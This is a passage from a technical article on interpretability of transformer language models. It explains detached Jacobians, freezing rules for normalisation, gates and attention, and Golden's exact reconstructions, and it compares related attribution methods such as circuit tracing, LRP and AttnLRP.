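| (10, 10) | (11, 13) | (0.914, 1.080) | (0.074, −0.063) |

A small embedding barely affects the direction of h. Once the embedding is large enough to dominate h, enlarging it further changes the direction very little. Along this line of inputs, the reconstruction is longest at about (2.24, 2.24), where it reaches 12 per cent of the output's length.

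### Later blocks

Suppose a second block follows the first, before the final normalisation. Its input is (2, 4), which normalises to (0.632, 1.265). As the embedding grows, this normalised vector changes at the rate (0.126, −0.063), the same numbers as before.

If the second block also multiplies by W, it adds (0.632, 3.795) to the residual stream but (0.126, −0.190) to the reconstruction, so the second entry has the wrong sign. A product of zeros would give no response.

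If the block instead contains a bilinear unit that multiplies the two normalised entries, the unit outputs 0.632 × 1.265 = 0.8. The first entry rises at a rate of 20 per cent of its value and the second falls at 5 per cent, so the product rises at about 15 per cent. The unit therefore contributes 0.15 times its output to the reconstruction, whereas on its own it would contribute 2 times its output.

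Attention changes in a similar way. In a later layer, the scores no longer grow by a common factor. The extra term becomes the covariance between the values and the scores' rates of change, and the values also change at their own rates. The component formulas therefore show where each error comes from but don't predict its size inside a trained model. The right angle after the final normalisation still holds in deep networks, but the 12 per cent ceiling in the example doesn't, because later blocks can amplify a small change in direction.

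### The freezing rules

Each component can be written as a matrix times its input, where the entries of the matrix may depend on that input:

f(x) = A(x)x.

When the input grows, both the vector x and the matrix change. By the product rule,

J(x)x = A(x)x + A′x = f(x) + A′x,

where A′ is the rate at which the matrix changes as the input is scaled up. The offset is therefore −A′x, and all the component errors are cases of this one term. For RMSNorm, the matrix contains 1/r, which shrinks as fast as x grows, so A′x cancels the output. For Swish, the matrix contains σ(a), and its change produces the excess a²σ(a)(1 − σ(a)). For attention, the changing weights produce twice the covariance. For ReLU, the matrix contains only ones and zeros, A′ is zero and the ordinary Jacobian already works.

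Freezing A makes software leave out A′ when it computes derivatives. The rules for the parts of a transformer are as follows.

| Component | Output | Freeze | Matrix that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without bias | Wx | nothing | W |
| Skip connection | x | nothing | I |
| RMSNorm | γ ⊙ x/r | r | diag(γ)/r |
| Swish | aσ(a) | σ(a) | diag(σ(a)) |
| GELU | aΦ(a) | Φ(a) | diag(Φ(a)) |
| SwiGLU | s(Wx) ⊙ Zx | s(Wx) | diag(s(Wx))Z |
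| Attention head | Σⱼ pⱼW_V xⱼ | pⱼ | pⱼW_V for each token j |

In LayerNorm, one freezes the standard deviation. Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU that replaces Φ(a) with a tanh-based formula, and Golden freezes the value of that formula.

For SwiGLU, Golden freezes the whole Swish factor and differentiates only Zx. In the earlier example with w = (1, −1), z = (1, 1) and the input (2, 1), the Swish factor is 0.731. Freezing it gives the gradient 0.731·(1, 1), and the reconstruction is 0.731·3 = 2.193, the correct output. Freezing only the sigmoid inside Swish would leave the doubling in place.

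The attention rule covers everything that determines the weights, including the softmax, the queries, the keys and any normalisation of queries and keys. So the token that supplies the query affects a head's frozen output only through its own value vector. Ali and colleagues point out that if a head's queries come from a separate sequence, that sequence receives zero total relevance.

A bias in a query or key changes the attention weights, so the frozen weights already include its effect. But a bias in a value, or in the matrix after the heads, adds a constant term, which the reconstruction misses because it only multiplies the input by a matrix. The models in Golden's main experiments have no biases in their linear layers, so the reconstruction can be exact.

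In PyTorch, the detach function does the freezing. Ali and colleagues implemented their method by adding a detach call to every attention head and LayerNorm, then running ordinary gradient × input. They note that the calculation takes no longer than it does without freezing, and usually takes less time, because the software computes fewer derivatives.

### From one component to the whole network

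Composing two frozen components multiplies their matrices, and a skip connection adds the identity. If Aₗ is the frozen matrix of block l, with its normalisation included, and F is the frozen final normalisation, a network of n blocks is

f(x) = F(I + Aₙ) … (I + A₂)(I + A₁)x.

For a prompt of several tokens, x contains all the embeddings, and the attention matrices mix information between positions. The product of the matrices in front of x is the detached Jacobian. Multiplying it by x gives the output because the network performs exactly these multiplications, in this order, when it runs. No layer is approximated, so only rounding error accumulates with depth.

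Multiplying out the brackets for two blocks gives

I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁.

Each term in the expanded product follows one route from the embeddings to the final normalisation, going through or bypassing each block. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with two blocks each, so there are 2⁵⁶ such routes, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Automatic differentiation computes the sum of the terms without listing them.

Golden describes the method as an extension of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues, 2021), which analysed attention-only transformers as linear circuits. Once the attention patterns are fixed, a head in such a model only adds and multiplies by constant matrices. The framework applied to small models without feedforward blocks or normalisation. Golden adds rules for those two parts, and bases the treatment of the variance on the batch normalisation in the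 image denoisers of Mohan and colleagues.

The resulting matrices apply to only one prompt. Golden calls the map "pointwise linear" to distinguish it from a ReLU network, where the same matrix applies throughout a region of input space. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.2 3B generates text from only the marker that opens every prompt. It predicts "The", then a space, then "201". The matrix that multiplies the marker's embedding is different at each of the three steps, although the marker stays the same.

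### Golden's measurements

The October 2025 version of Golden's paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tests the method on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest of which is Qwen 3 14B. An appendix adds Phi 4, Mistral's Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. The main demonstration uses the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which refers to the county at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only" and Gemma 3 4B predicts "Golden".

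For each model, Golden plots every entry of the predicted output embedding against the corresponding entry of the reconstructions from the detached and ordinary Jacobians. The points for the detached Jacobian fall on the diagonal, while those for the ordinary Jacobian are visibly far from it. In double precision, the length of the detached Jacobian's error is less than 10⁻¹³ times the length of the output.

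Golden's earlier paper used less precise arithmetic and reached larger errors, which it measured with standard deviations instead of lengths.

| Arithmetic | Gap between 1 and the next number | Relative error of the detached reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | below 10⁻¹³ |

The error shrinks by roughly ten orders of magnitude as the arithmetic becomes more precise. A missing term in the algebra would have left an error that didn't shrink, so what remains is almost certainly due to rounding. Golden's earlier experiments also include a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

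The reconstruction must be exact if the rules are applied correctly, so this success mainly tests the code and confirms that the models have no additive constants on the path from the embeddings to the output. It is weak evidence about how the models work. The ordinary Jacobian fails, as the theory predicts, but a scatter plot for one prompt doesn't show how much normalisation, gates and attention each contribute to the error.

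How badly the ordinary Jacobian should fail depends on where the output vector is taken. Golden calls this vector the "predicted output embedding", which suggests the one that enters the unembedding matrix, after the final normalisation. Elsewhere the paper calls the vector's entries the units of the last transformer layer, which could mean the residual stream before that step. If the vector is taken after the normalisation, the ordinary reconstruction must be perpendicular to it once the gain is undone. This restriction doesn't apply before the normalisation. In the two-dimensional network, for example, the ordinary reconstruction of h = (2, 4) is (1, 1), which points roughly in the right direction but has an error of 71 per cent. The detached Jacobian is exact in both places, and Golden reports that it also reproduces the output of every layer and of the attention and feedforward blocks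 within each layer.

### The cost of the matrices

The reconstruction alone takes little compute because it requires only the product of the detached Jacobian with one vector, but the full matrices take more. For eight tokens of Llama 3.2 3B, they contain about 75 million entries. Golden reports that computing them took about 10 seconds in 32-bit arithmetic, and 20 seconds for the same prompt in Qwen 3 14B in 64-bit arithmetic.

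For longer prompts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, which finds a matrix's largest singular values by repeatedly multiplying the matrix with vectors, without storing it. On Gemma 3 4B, Golden computes the top 16 singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens. With one singular vector per token, the longest prompt tested had just over 400 tokens. Keeping only a few singular vectors makes the reconstruction inexact, so Golden's precision results apply only to the full matrices, and therefore to short prompts.

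### Low stable rank

Golden's more substantive finding concerns the singular values of the matrices. The stable rank of a matrix with singular values S₁, S₂ and so on is

R = (S₁² + S₂² + …) / (largest S)².

The stable rank equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and 3,072 for an identity matrix of the size used in Llama 3.2 3B. A matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, although its rank is 3.

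Golden calculated the stable rank for 100 short phrases, such as "To see" and "Will break", in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. For the first token, the average was 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen, but these values aren't directly comparable because only Llama's input starts with a special marker. Later tokens had higher values in Qwen than in Llama. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces and that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation.

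The stable rank alone doesn't establish the second claim. With a stable rank of 1.06, the second-largest singular value can still be almost a quarter of the largest. A singular direction's contribution to the output also depends on the size of the embedding's component along it. In the two-dimensional network, the detached Jacobian diag(0.632, 1.265) has a stable rank of 1.25, but keeping only the direction with the largest singular value changes the output from (0.632, 1.265) to (0, 1.265), an error of 45 per cent. A direct test would remove singular vectors one at a time and measure the reconstruction error after each removal.

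Golden also translates singular vectors into words. Multiplying an output direction by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token, and the highest-scoring tokens represent that direction. For an input direction, Golden finds the tokens whose embeddings point most nearly the same way. With the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest output directions give candidates for the next word, including "most" and "first". The input directions give variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the prompt.

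The same procedure works on the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers produce unintelligible tokens. Words for bridges, exits and highways appear clearly by layer 25, and the prediction "only" becomes prominent later. In Llama 3.2 3B, Golden found that the stable rank of the map from the embeddings to a given layer falls steadily with depth, but that of individual layers' maps has a large peak near the end.

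Golden compared the two models' decoded words for the 100 phrases. For 21 phrases, both models' strongest output directions gave similar, common continuations. For 38, Qwen's weaker directions gave related words in other languages, such as the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window for "The broken". For 33, Qwen's weaker directions gave fragments of words, and for 14, Llama's words were more abstract than Qwen's. The counts add up to 106, so some phrases belong to more than one group. The counts also depend on a reader's judgement of short word lists, especially of which words are abstract and which are concrete, so they are more useful as examples than as measurements of how the models differ.

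### A pilot test of steering

Steering changes a model's output by altering its internal state while it runs. The usual method adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer. Golden instead takes the detached Jacobian up to an intermediate layer L for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge", and applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt:

new state = λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J⁺_L(x_steer) x_new.

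Here f_L(x_new) is the layer's normal output for the new prompt, J⁺_L(x_steer) is the detached Jacobian computed from the Golden Gate phrase, and λ sets the balance between them. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The paper gives one example for each of three models. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B's continuation of a sentence about a trip to Arizona placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon and described it as possibly the name of a trail. Gemma 3 12B's output described it as a Broadway show. Golden presents these as pilot results, but also as validation that the detached Jacobian "captures actual semantic representations".

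The steering results suggest that the matrix carries information about the phrase. The matrix is exact only for the embeddings of "The Golden Gate", and the experiment multiplies it by different ones, so the results don't depend on its exactness. Low stable rank may explain them more simply. If one singular value dominates, the matrix sends almost every input along the same output direction, and the method comes close to adding a steering vector that is fixed except for its size and sign, which depend on the new prompt. Comparing the method with an ordinary steering vector, and with the ordinary Jacobian of the same phrase, would show whether freezing makes any difference.

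A component's frozen contribution also doesn't predict the effect of removing it, because removal changes the normalisation factor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the two differ by about 50 per cent on average for attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

### An earlier measurement

Three years before Golden's paper, Ali and colleagues tested two trained transformers. One classified film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The other, a graph transformer, recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, with patches of each image as the nodes of a graph. For each example, the researchers added up the gradient × input attribution scores of all the input features and compared the total with the model's output score. They repeated this with the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators frozen. The input features were the embeddings after position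 information had been added, so that information counted as part of the input and not as a constant.

With freezing, the totals followed the output scores much more closely in both models. Small discrepancies remained, which Ali and colleagues attribute to biases in the linear layers. Without freezing, conservation failed, and on MNIST the totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

Ali and colleagues describe the anticorrelation as surprising. The total is the radial derivative of the score, so if the totals for high-scoring digits are negative, enlarging all the embeddings slightly would lower those scores. The second output of the two-dimensional network, 1.265, behaves this way, with a reconstruction of −0.063. As the embedding grows, it makes up more of the residual stream, and the block that raised the second entry has less influence. The same dilution could occur in the MNIST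 model, where larger embeddings would weaken the evidence the layers add. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Running the model with its embeddings scaled up by 1 per cent would show whether the high scores fall, and recording each block's contribution during that run would show whether dilution is the cause.

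## What the exact linear map leaves out

The detached Jacobian reproduces a model's output to within rounding error, but so do infinitely many other matrices, most of which carry almost no information about the model. Its value as an explanation therefore depends on how it is built. Freezing the gates, normalisation factors and attention weights also omits every effect the input has through them, so the matrix can mispredict the effects of small edits and cannot explain why a head attended to one token instead of another.

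### Other matrices that reproduce the output

For any nonzero input x with output y, the matrix

M = yxᵀ/(xᵀx)

maps x to y, because the xᵀx that appears when M multiplies x cancels the denominator. In the two-dimensional network of the previous section, the embedding (1, 1) gives the output (0.632, 1.265). M then has rows (0.316, 0.316) and (0.632, 0.632), while the detached Jacobian is diag(0.632, 1.265). Both return the output exactly.

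If a matrix maps x to zero, adding it to the linear map gives another map that reproduces the output exactly. For an eight-token input to Llama 3.2 3B, exact reconstruction imposes 3,072 conditions on about 75 million matrix entries, so it leaves nearly all of them undetermined.

With several tokens, M for token i is yxᵢᵀ divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the embeddings. Each token's share of the output is then proportional to the squared length of its embedding, regardless of how the model used the token. The matrix for each token has one output direction, y, and one input direction, xᵢ. Decoding these directions as Golden does would give the model's most likely next tokens and the input token itself.

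Golden's strongest directions for the Marin prompt decode to much the same words, which are therefore weak evidence that the detached Jacobian has captured the computation. The weaker directions are better evidence because M has none. For example, M could not produce the related Chinese words that Golden found in Qwen's weaker directions.

### What the network's own weights add

M depends only on the input and the output, so two networks that compute the same output from the same input in different ways have the same M. The detached Jacobian is built from each network's weights, so it would generally differ between the two.

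Golden reports that the method also reproduces intermediate outputs, but on its own this is not much more restrictive than reproducing the final output. One can build a rank-one matrix for each layer from that layer's input and output. These matrices reproduce every intermediate output and their product is M again, but they still have no connection to the weights.

The weights matter because they constrain what the matrix does to other inputs. In the two-dimensional network, no weight connects the first entry to the second. If the embedding changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the true output becomes (1.414, 0). The detached Jacobian computed at (1, 1) gives (0.632, 0), which is too short but points in the right direction. M gives (0.316, 0.632), whose larger entry should be zero.

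This is a good reason to prefer the detached Jacobian to M, but the detached Jacobian isn't unique, because wherever the network multiplies two signals, someone has to choose which one to freeze.

### Dividing the credit for a product

The gated unit s(x₁)x₂, where s is Swish, outputs 5.285 at the input (2, 3). The table shows three ways to reconstruct this output exactly, with the ordinary derivatives for comparison.

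| Frozen | Derivatives | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Swish factor s(x₁) | 0 and 1.762 | 0 | 5.285 | 5.285 |
| The sigmoid and x₂ | 2.642 and 0 | 5.285 | 0 | 5.285 |
| The sigmoid, with both derivatives then halved | 1.321 and 0.881 | 2.642 | 2.642 | 5.285 |
| Nothing | 3.272 and 1.762 | 6.545 | 5.285 | 11.829 |

Any weighted average of the first two rows is also exact, so reconstruction can't show whether to attribute all, half or none of the output to x₁.

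For SwiGLU, Golden uses the first row's rule, which freezes Swish(Wx) and differentiates Zx. Golden justifies the freezing rules by noting that each activation function contains a linear term, which can stay in the derivative while the nonlinear part is held constant. But SwiGLU contains two linear terms, Wx and Zx. Golden freezes Wx, the term that enters the sigmoid, even though the rule for Swish on its own keeps that term in the derivative.

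The choice can move credit from one word to another. Suppose an earlier attention layer has copied information from two words to the same position. If W reads only the first word's information and Z reads only the second's, Golden's rule credits the whole unit to the second word, while the rule in the table's second row credits it to the first. An equal split, which Arora and colleagues use, credits both words.

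In a bilinear unit, nothing about the two factors suggests which one to freeze. Exchanging W and Z leaves the unit's function unchanged, but a rule that always freezes the W factor now freezes the other signal, and all the credit moves to the signal that was frozen before. Unlike the ordinary Jacobian, which depends only on the function the network computes, the detached Jacobian also depends on how that function is written.

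Attention allows a similar choice. Freezing the weights attributes a head's whole output to the values. Alternatively, one can write each weight pⱼ as its score sⱼ times the ratio pⱼ/sⱼ, then freeze the ratios, the query and the values. The remaining expression is linear in the keys, and it attributes the whole output to them. It returns the same output as long as no score is zero. Few researchers would choose such an artificial description of a head, but it still meets the requirement of exactness.

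### Predicting small edits

Write the network as f(x) = A(x)x, where A(x) is the detached Jacobian. If the input changes from x to x′, the output changes by

A(x)(x′ − x) + [A(x′) − A(x)]x′.

The detached Jacobian at x gives only the first term. The second term contains the changes in gates, denominators and attention weights, and it can be as large as the first even when the edit is tiny.

In the example above, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 increases the output by 0.328. The ordinary derivative predicts 0.327. Freezing the Swish factor gives a prediction of zero, freezing the sigmoid and x₂ gives 0.264, and the equal split gives 0.132. These last three predictions remain wrong by about the same percentage even for smaller edits.

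The matrix with the Swish factor frozen isn't the derivative of some other function either. Its entries are 0 and s(x₁) at every input. If a function's derivative with respect to x₁ is always zero, the function doesn't depend on x₁, so its derivative with respect to x₂ can't depend on x₁ either. But the second entry, s(x₁), does depend on x₁. The frozen entries are the derivatives of a different linear function at each input.

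Normalisation causes the same problem. Raising only the first entry of the embedding (1, 1) to 1.01 changes the two-dimensional network's output by (0.0057, −0.0029), which the ordinary Jacobian predicts to within rounding. The detached Jacobian predicts (0.0063, 0) because it holds the denominators fixed, and their growth is what lowers the second output. In an attention head with frozen attention weights, the detached Jacobian predicts no effect from an edit that changes only the query.

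The detached Jacobian can still predict the effect of a large edit more accurately than the ordinary Jacobian, though neither is guaranteed to be accurate for large edits. For the change from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the ordinary Jacobian predicts an output of (1.075, 1.044), which is further from the true output of (1.414, 0) than the detached Jacobian's prediction of (0.632, 0).

Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the point where it was computed, and expects it to be "extremely different" a short distance away in embedding space. How short that distance is depends on the model. Gates, denominators and attention weights all vary continuously, so a small enough step barely changes the matrix. But using the matrix from the new point wouldn't fix the prediction, because the missing term also includes the change in the matrix.

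Golden replies that language models read tokens, whose embeddings come from a fixed list. A real prompt never contains an embedding slightly different from the one for "bridge", so Golden sees no obvious need to examine nearby embeddings.

This is a fair reply if the question is only how the model's actual output is made up, but it doesn't help explain how that output would change if the prompt did. The natural way to change a prompt is to replace one token with another, which is usually a much larger change than the edits above and can alter every gate and attention weight that depends on that token. Golden's method handles a replacement by calculating a new matrix for the new prompt, which describes the new output but doesn't predict it.

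The reply also applies only to the embeddings. Past the first layer, the residual stream isn't limited to a list of vectors, and researchers often change it by arbitrary amounts, as in Golden's own steering experiment.

### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, uses the same kind of freezing to study individual steps inside a model. It explains a model's response to a prompt with a graph. Most of the nodes are features, learned units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as the name "Sally". An edge shows how much one feature contributes to another.

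The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the model's feedforward blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, activates when its input exceeds a threshold, and contributes to the imitated outputs of the feedforward blocks at that layer and later layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

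The "local replacement model" for each prompt freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt, and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one. All its activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly.

Everything between one feature and the next is now linear. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is s's activation times the derivative of t's input with respect to that activation, computed with the nonlinear parts frozen. This is gradient × input with a detached Jacobian, applied between features instead of from the embeddings to the output. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold is applied.

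The method doesn't require choosing which factor of a gated unit to freeze, as Golden must with SwiGLU, because no derivative passes through the original feedforward blocks. The transcoder's features replace those blocks but imitate them imperfectly. In the largest run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. The error terms restore the exact match, but they have no inputs, so they can't be traced back any further in the graph. On one prompt, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

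Ameisen and colleagues state that an exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They tested this by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size.

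These numbers show how differently two models can respond to an edit even when they match exactly on one prompt. They don't measure the effect of freezing alone, because the transcoder is also an approximation. Freezing the same quantities while keeping the original feedforward blocks would separate the two causes.

The graphs do help predict how features affect one another. When the researchers switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the size of that effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph.

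### Why a head attended where it did

Frozen attention patterns show what a head moved from one position to another, but not why it attended to the source position. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the prompt has a sentence about visits to Aunt Sally and then a second sentence that breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph connects features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the last word of the prompt.

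The graph for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap by explaining the attention scores. Once the normalisation is made linear, the query and the key behind a score are each a linear function of the residual stream at their own position. If both residual vectors are sums of features, the score expands into one term for every pair of features.

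Suppose that the query position has two features with activations 2 and 1, and the key position has two with activations 3 and 1. If the head's weights give the four pairs strengths of 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, the score is

2·3·0.5 + 2·1·0.1 + 1·3·(−0.2) + 1·1·0.4 = 3 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.

The first pair accounts for most of the score. A real model also has terms for biases and for whatever the features don't reconstruct.

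Crediting pairs of features avoids having to divide a product between its two factors. If a score of 3 depends on both "first name" in the query and "title before a name" in the key, the pair gets credit for the full 3. But this method produces many terms. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 pairs.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph. Because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of attention layers, they place features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This loses the transcoder's linear treatment of the feedforward blocks, and they warn that the resulting attributions may apply only to one prompt or be hard to interpret.

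In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads appear to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the aunt-and-uncle-name features on "Sally", only where they entered the attention scores of selected heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

To get this result, the researchers had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves. A calculation with frozen attention leaves out this response, so here it would overestimate the effect of changing a few heads.

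Attention patterns matter even more when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but "No" if the colour in the question is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features behind the answer, and the differences between them don't explain why the answers are opposite. The difference is in which heads carry the information, since one group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An explanation with frozen attention would therefore leave out how the model compares the colour with the fruit.

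The method explains scores, not the attention weights that the softmax computes from them. A pair that adds 3 to the score of every token has no effect on the weights, although it may be the largest term in each score. To explain why a head attended to one token over others, a researcher also has to examine the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues compute those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

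Other researchers have tried to describe heads more generally. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into rules. Under each rule, a particular output feature becomes more or less likely when one feature appears somewhere before another in the text. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) divide the space that queries and keys share into a few small subspaces with recognisable meanings. An attention score is high when the query and key align within one of these subspaces. In language models, they found subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model tracks which items in a text belong together.

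A head may also play different roles on different prompts, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. HeadVis, a tool Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, helps researchers check this by combining a head's attention patterns over a broad range of text with the features that drive its scores and outputs.

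## What the failure means for attribution scores

Gradient × input scores add up to J(x)x, so any error in the reconstruction also violates conservation, meaning that the scores do not sum to the output. The errors affect some inputs more than others, so they can change the ranking of the inputs as well as the total. Freezing restores the total and usually improves the ranking in published tests. But even scores that sum exactly to the output may not predict how the output would change if the input changed.

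### How the ranking changes

If every score were wrong by the same nonzero factor, the order of the inputs would survive. In a transformer the error depends on the route from the input to the output. Suppose that x₁ passes through a linear layer and x₂ through a squared unit:

f = 3x₁ + 2x₂².

At (1, 1) the linear part contributes 3 and the squared part contributes 2. The gradient × input scores are 3 and 4, so x₂ now ranks first.

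Normalisation can also reverse the order of the inputs' scores. In the RMSNorm example with input (3, 4), let f be the sum of the two outputs, 0.849 + 1.131 = 1.980. With the denominator frozen, the scores are 0.849 for the 3 and 1.131 for the 4. The ordinary scores are 0.136 and −0.136. The negative score correctly reflects how f changes. Raising the 4 to 4.1 lowers f by about 0.0035, because the denominator grows proportionally faster than the sum of the inputs.

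Researchers usually add up the scores of a token's entries to get one score per token. In a single-layer pre-norm transformer, this gives every token before the last a score of zero if ε is left out. Earlier tokens can affect the prediction, which is made at the last position, only through attention, and attention uses their normalised vectors. Scaling a token's embedding leaves its normalised vector unchanged, so the scores of its entries sum to zero however much the model relies on the token. With more layers the scores are no longer zero, but they measure how the output responds to a shift in the balance between the embedding and what the layers have added to it.

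### Repairing attention and normalisation separately

Ali and colleagues started from the fact that gradient × input is itself a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The chain rule turns the scores at a component's output into scores at its input:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) (xᵢ/yⱼ) R(yⱼ).

This makes it possible to check conservation one component at a time. If every component passes on exactly the total it receives, so does the network. Ali and colleagues kept the ordinary rule for most components and replaced it where it failed. When the attention weights are frozen, each token receives a share of R(yⱼ) proportional to its term in the weighted sum. In the earlier two-token head with values of 1 and −1, the terms are 0.731 and −0.269. If the quantity being explained is the head's output of 0.462, those terms are the tokens' scores.

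The test of the rankings started with a sentence made entirely of "unknown" tokens and restored the real words in order of their scores, highest first. A good ranking should quickly raise the probability of the correct class, so the result is the area under the curve of that probability as words are restored, and higher is better. For graph transformers, the test added nodes to an empty graph instead. The table gives results for five of the nine datasets.

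| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Hate speech in tweets | BACE molecules | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm denominators frozen | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both frozen | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

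Freezing both the attention weights and LayerNorm was best on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from LayerNorm. Freezing only the attention weights gave a slightly worse ranking than plain gradient × input on two datasets and no improvement on MNIST. A second test removed the inputs with the smallest absolute attribution scores first and measured how far the model's output moved. Freezing both was again best on every dataset, and freezing only the attention weights was worse than freezing neither on three. These results fit the algebra, since normalisation removes nearly all of a component's reconstruction, whereas the error from attention varies with the attention scores and can be small.

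The MNIST column also shows that attribution scores can give a good ranking even when their total is wrong. The sums of the gradient × input scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, yet their ranking was nearly as good as that of the repaired scores (0.942 against 0.948). Checking conservation is therefore a poor substitute for testing the ranking directly.

These tests replace words, so scores that predict the effect of large edits do better on them. A sentence full of unknown tokens is also unlike ordinary text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the repair did not cover the activation functions in the feedforward blocks, so the excess from GELU remained.

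### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Freezing attention weights gives no credit to the queries and keys that produced them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) replaces freezing with a rule that passes credit back through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

In their general method, Achtibat and colleagues take the linear approximation of each operation at its current input, then divide the relevance in proportion to the terms of that approximation. The approximation usually has a constant term, the operation's offset, which absorbs some of the relevance, so the scores of the inputs alone no longer sum to the output. They count the absorbed part as preserved, following the older LRP practice of treating a bias as an extra neuron.

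They apply the recipe differently to each component:

- An activation function acting on one number has only one input, which receives all the relevance. This is equivalent to freezing the gate in Swish or GELU.
- A product is zero when both its factors are zero, so it gets no constant term. Each factor receives half the relevance, which is also the division that Shapley values from game theory give for a product of two factors with a baseline of zero.
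- The softmax keeps its constant term, because with N scores all equal to zero it outputs 1/N for each, not zero.

For scores s and attention weights p, the softmax rule is

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σⱼ R(pⱼ)).

In the two-token head with scores of 1 and 0, the output is 0.462. The product rule assigns half of it, 0.231, to the values and the other half to the attention weights. The softmax rule then passes 0.197 to the first score and nothing to the second. The query and key each receive half of that 0.197. In total, 0.428 reaches the head's inputs, and the softmax's constant term absorbs the remaining 0.034, or 7 per cent of the output.

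The loss is larger when attention is saturated. With scores of 10 and 0, the output is almost 1. The rule assigns about 0.5 of it to the attention weights, but only 0.0005 passes back through the softmax to the scores, so nearly half the relevance is lost to the constant term. The rule therefore gives the queries and keys almost no credit in heads where one score is much larger than the others, for the same reason that ordinary gradients do.

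Adding the same number to every attention score also changes the relevance, even though the attention weights stay the same. Raising the two scores from 1 and 0 to 6 and 5 changes their relevance from 0.197 and 0 to 1.18 and −0.98. The sum stays at 0.197, but the two tokens' keys now receive large relevance values of opposite sign.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on models including LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. They reported more faithful attributions than the alternatives, using about as much computation as one backward pass. They also used relevance to find individual neurons. In their example, the model completed the prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". They switched off the neuron behind that answer and activated others associated with arid climates or sweets, which changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store". These interventions are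 stronger evidence than the scores alone because they confirm that the selected neurons affect the answer.

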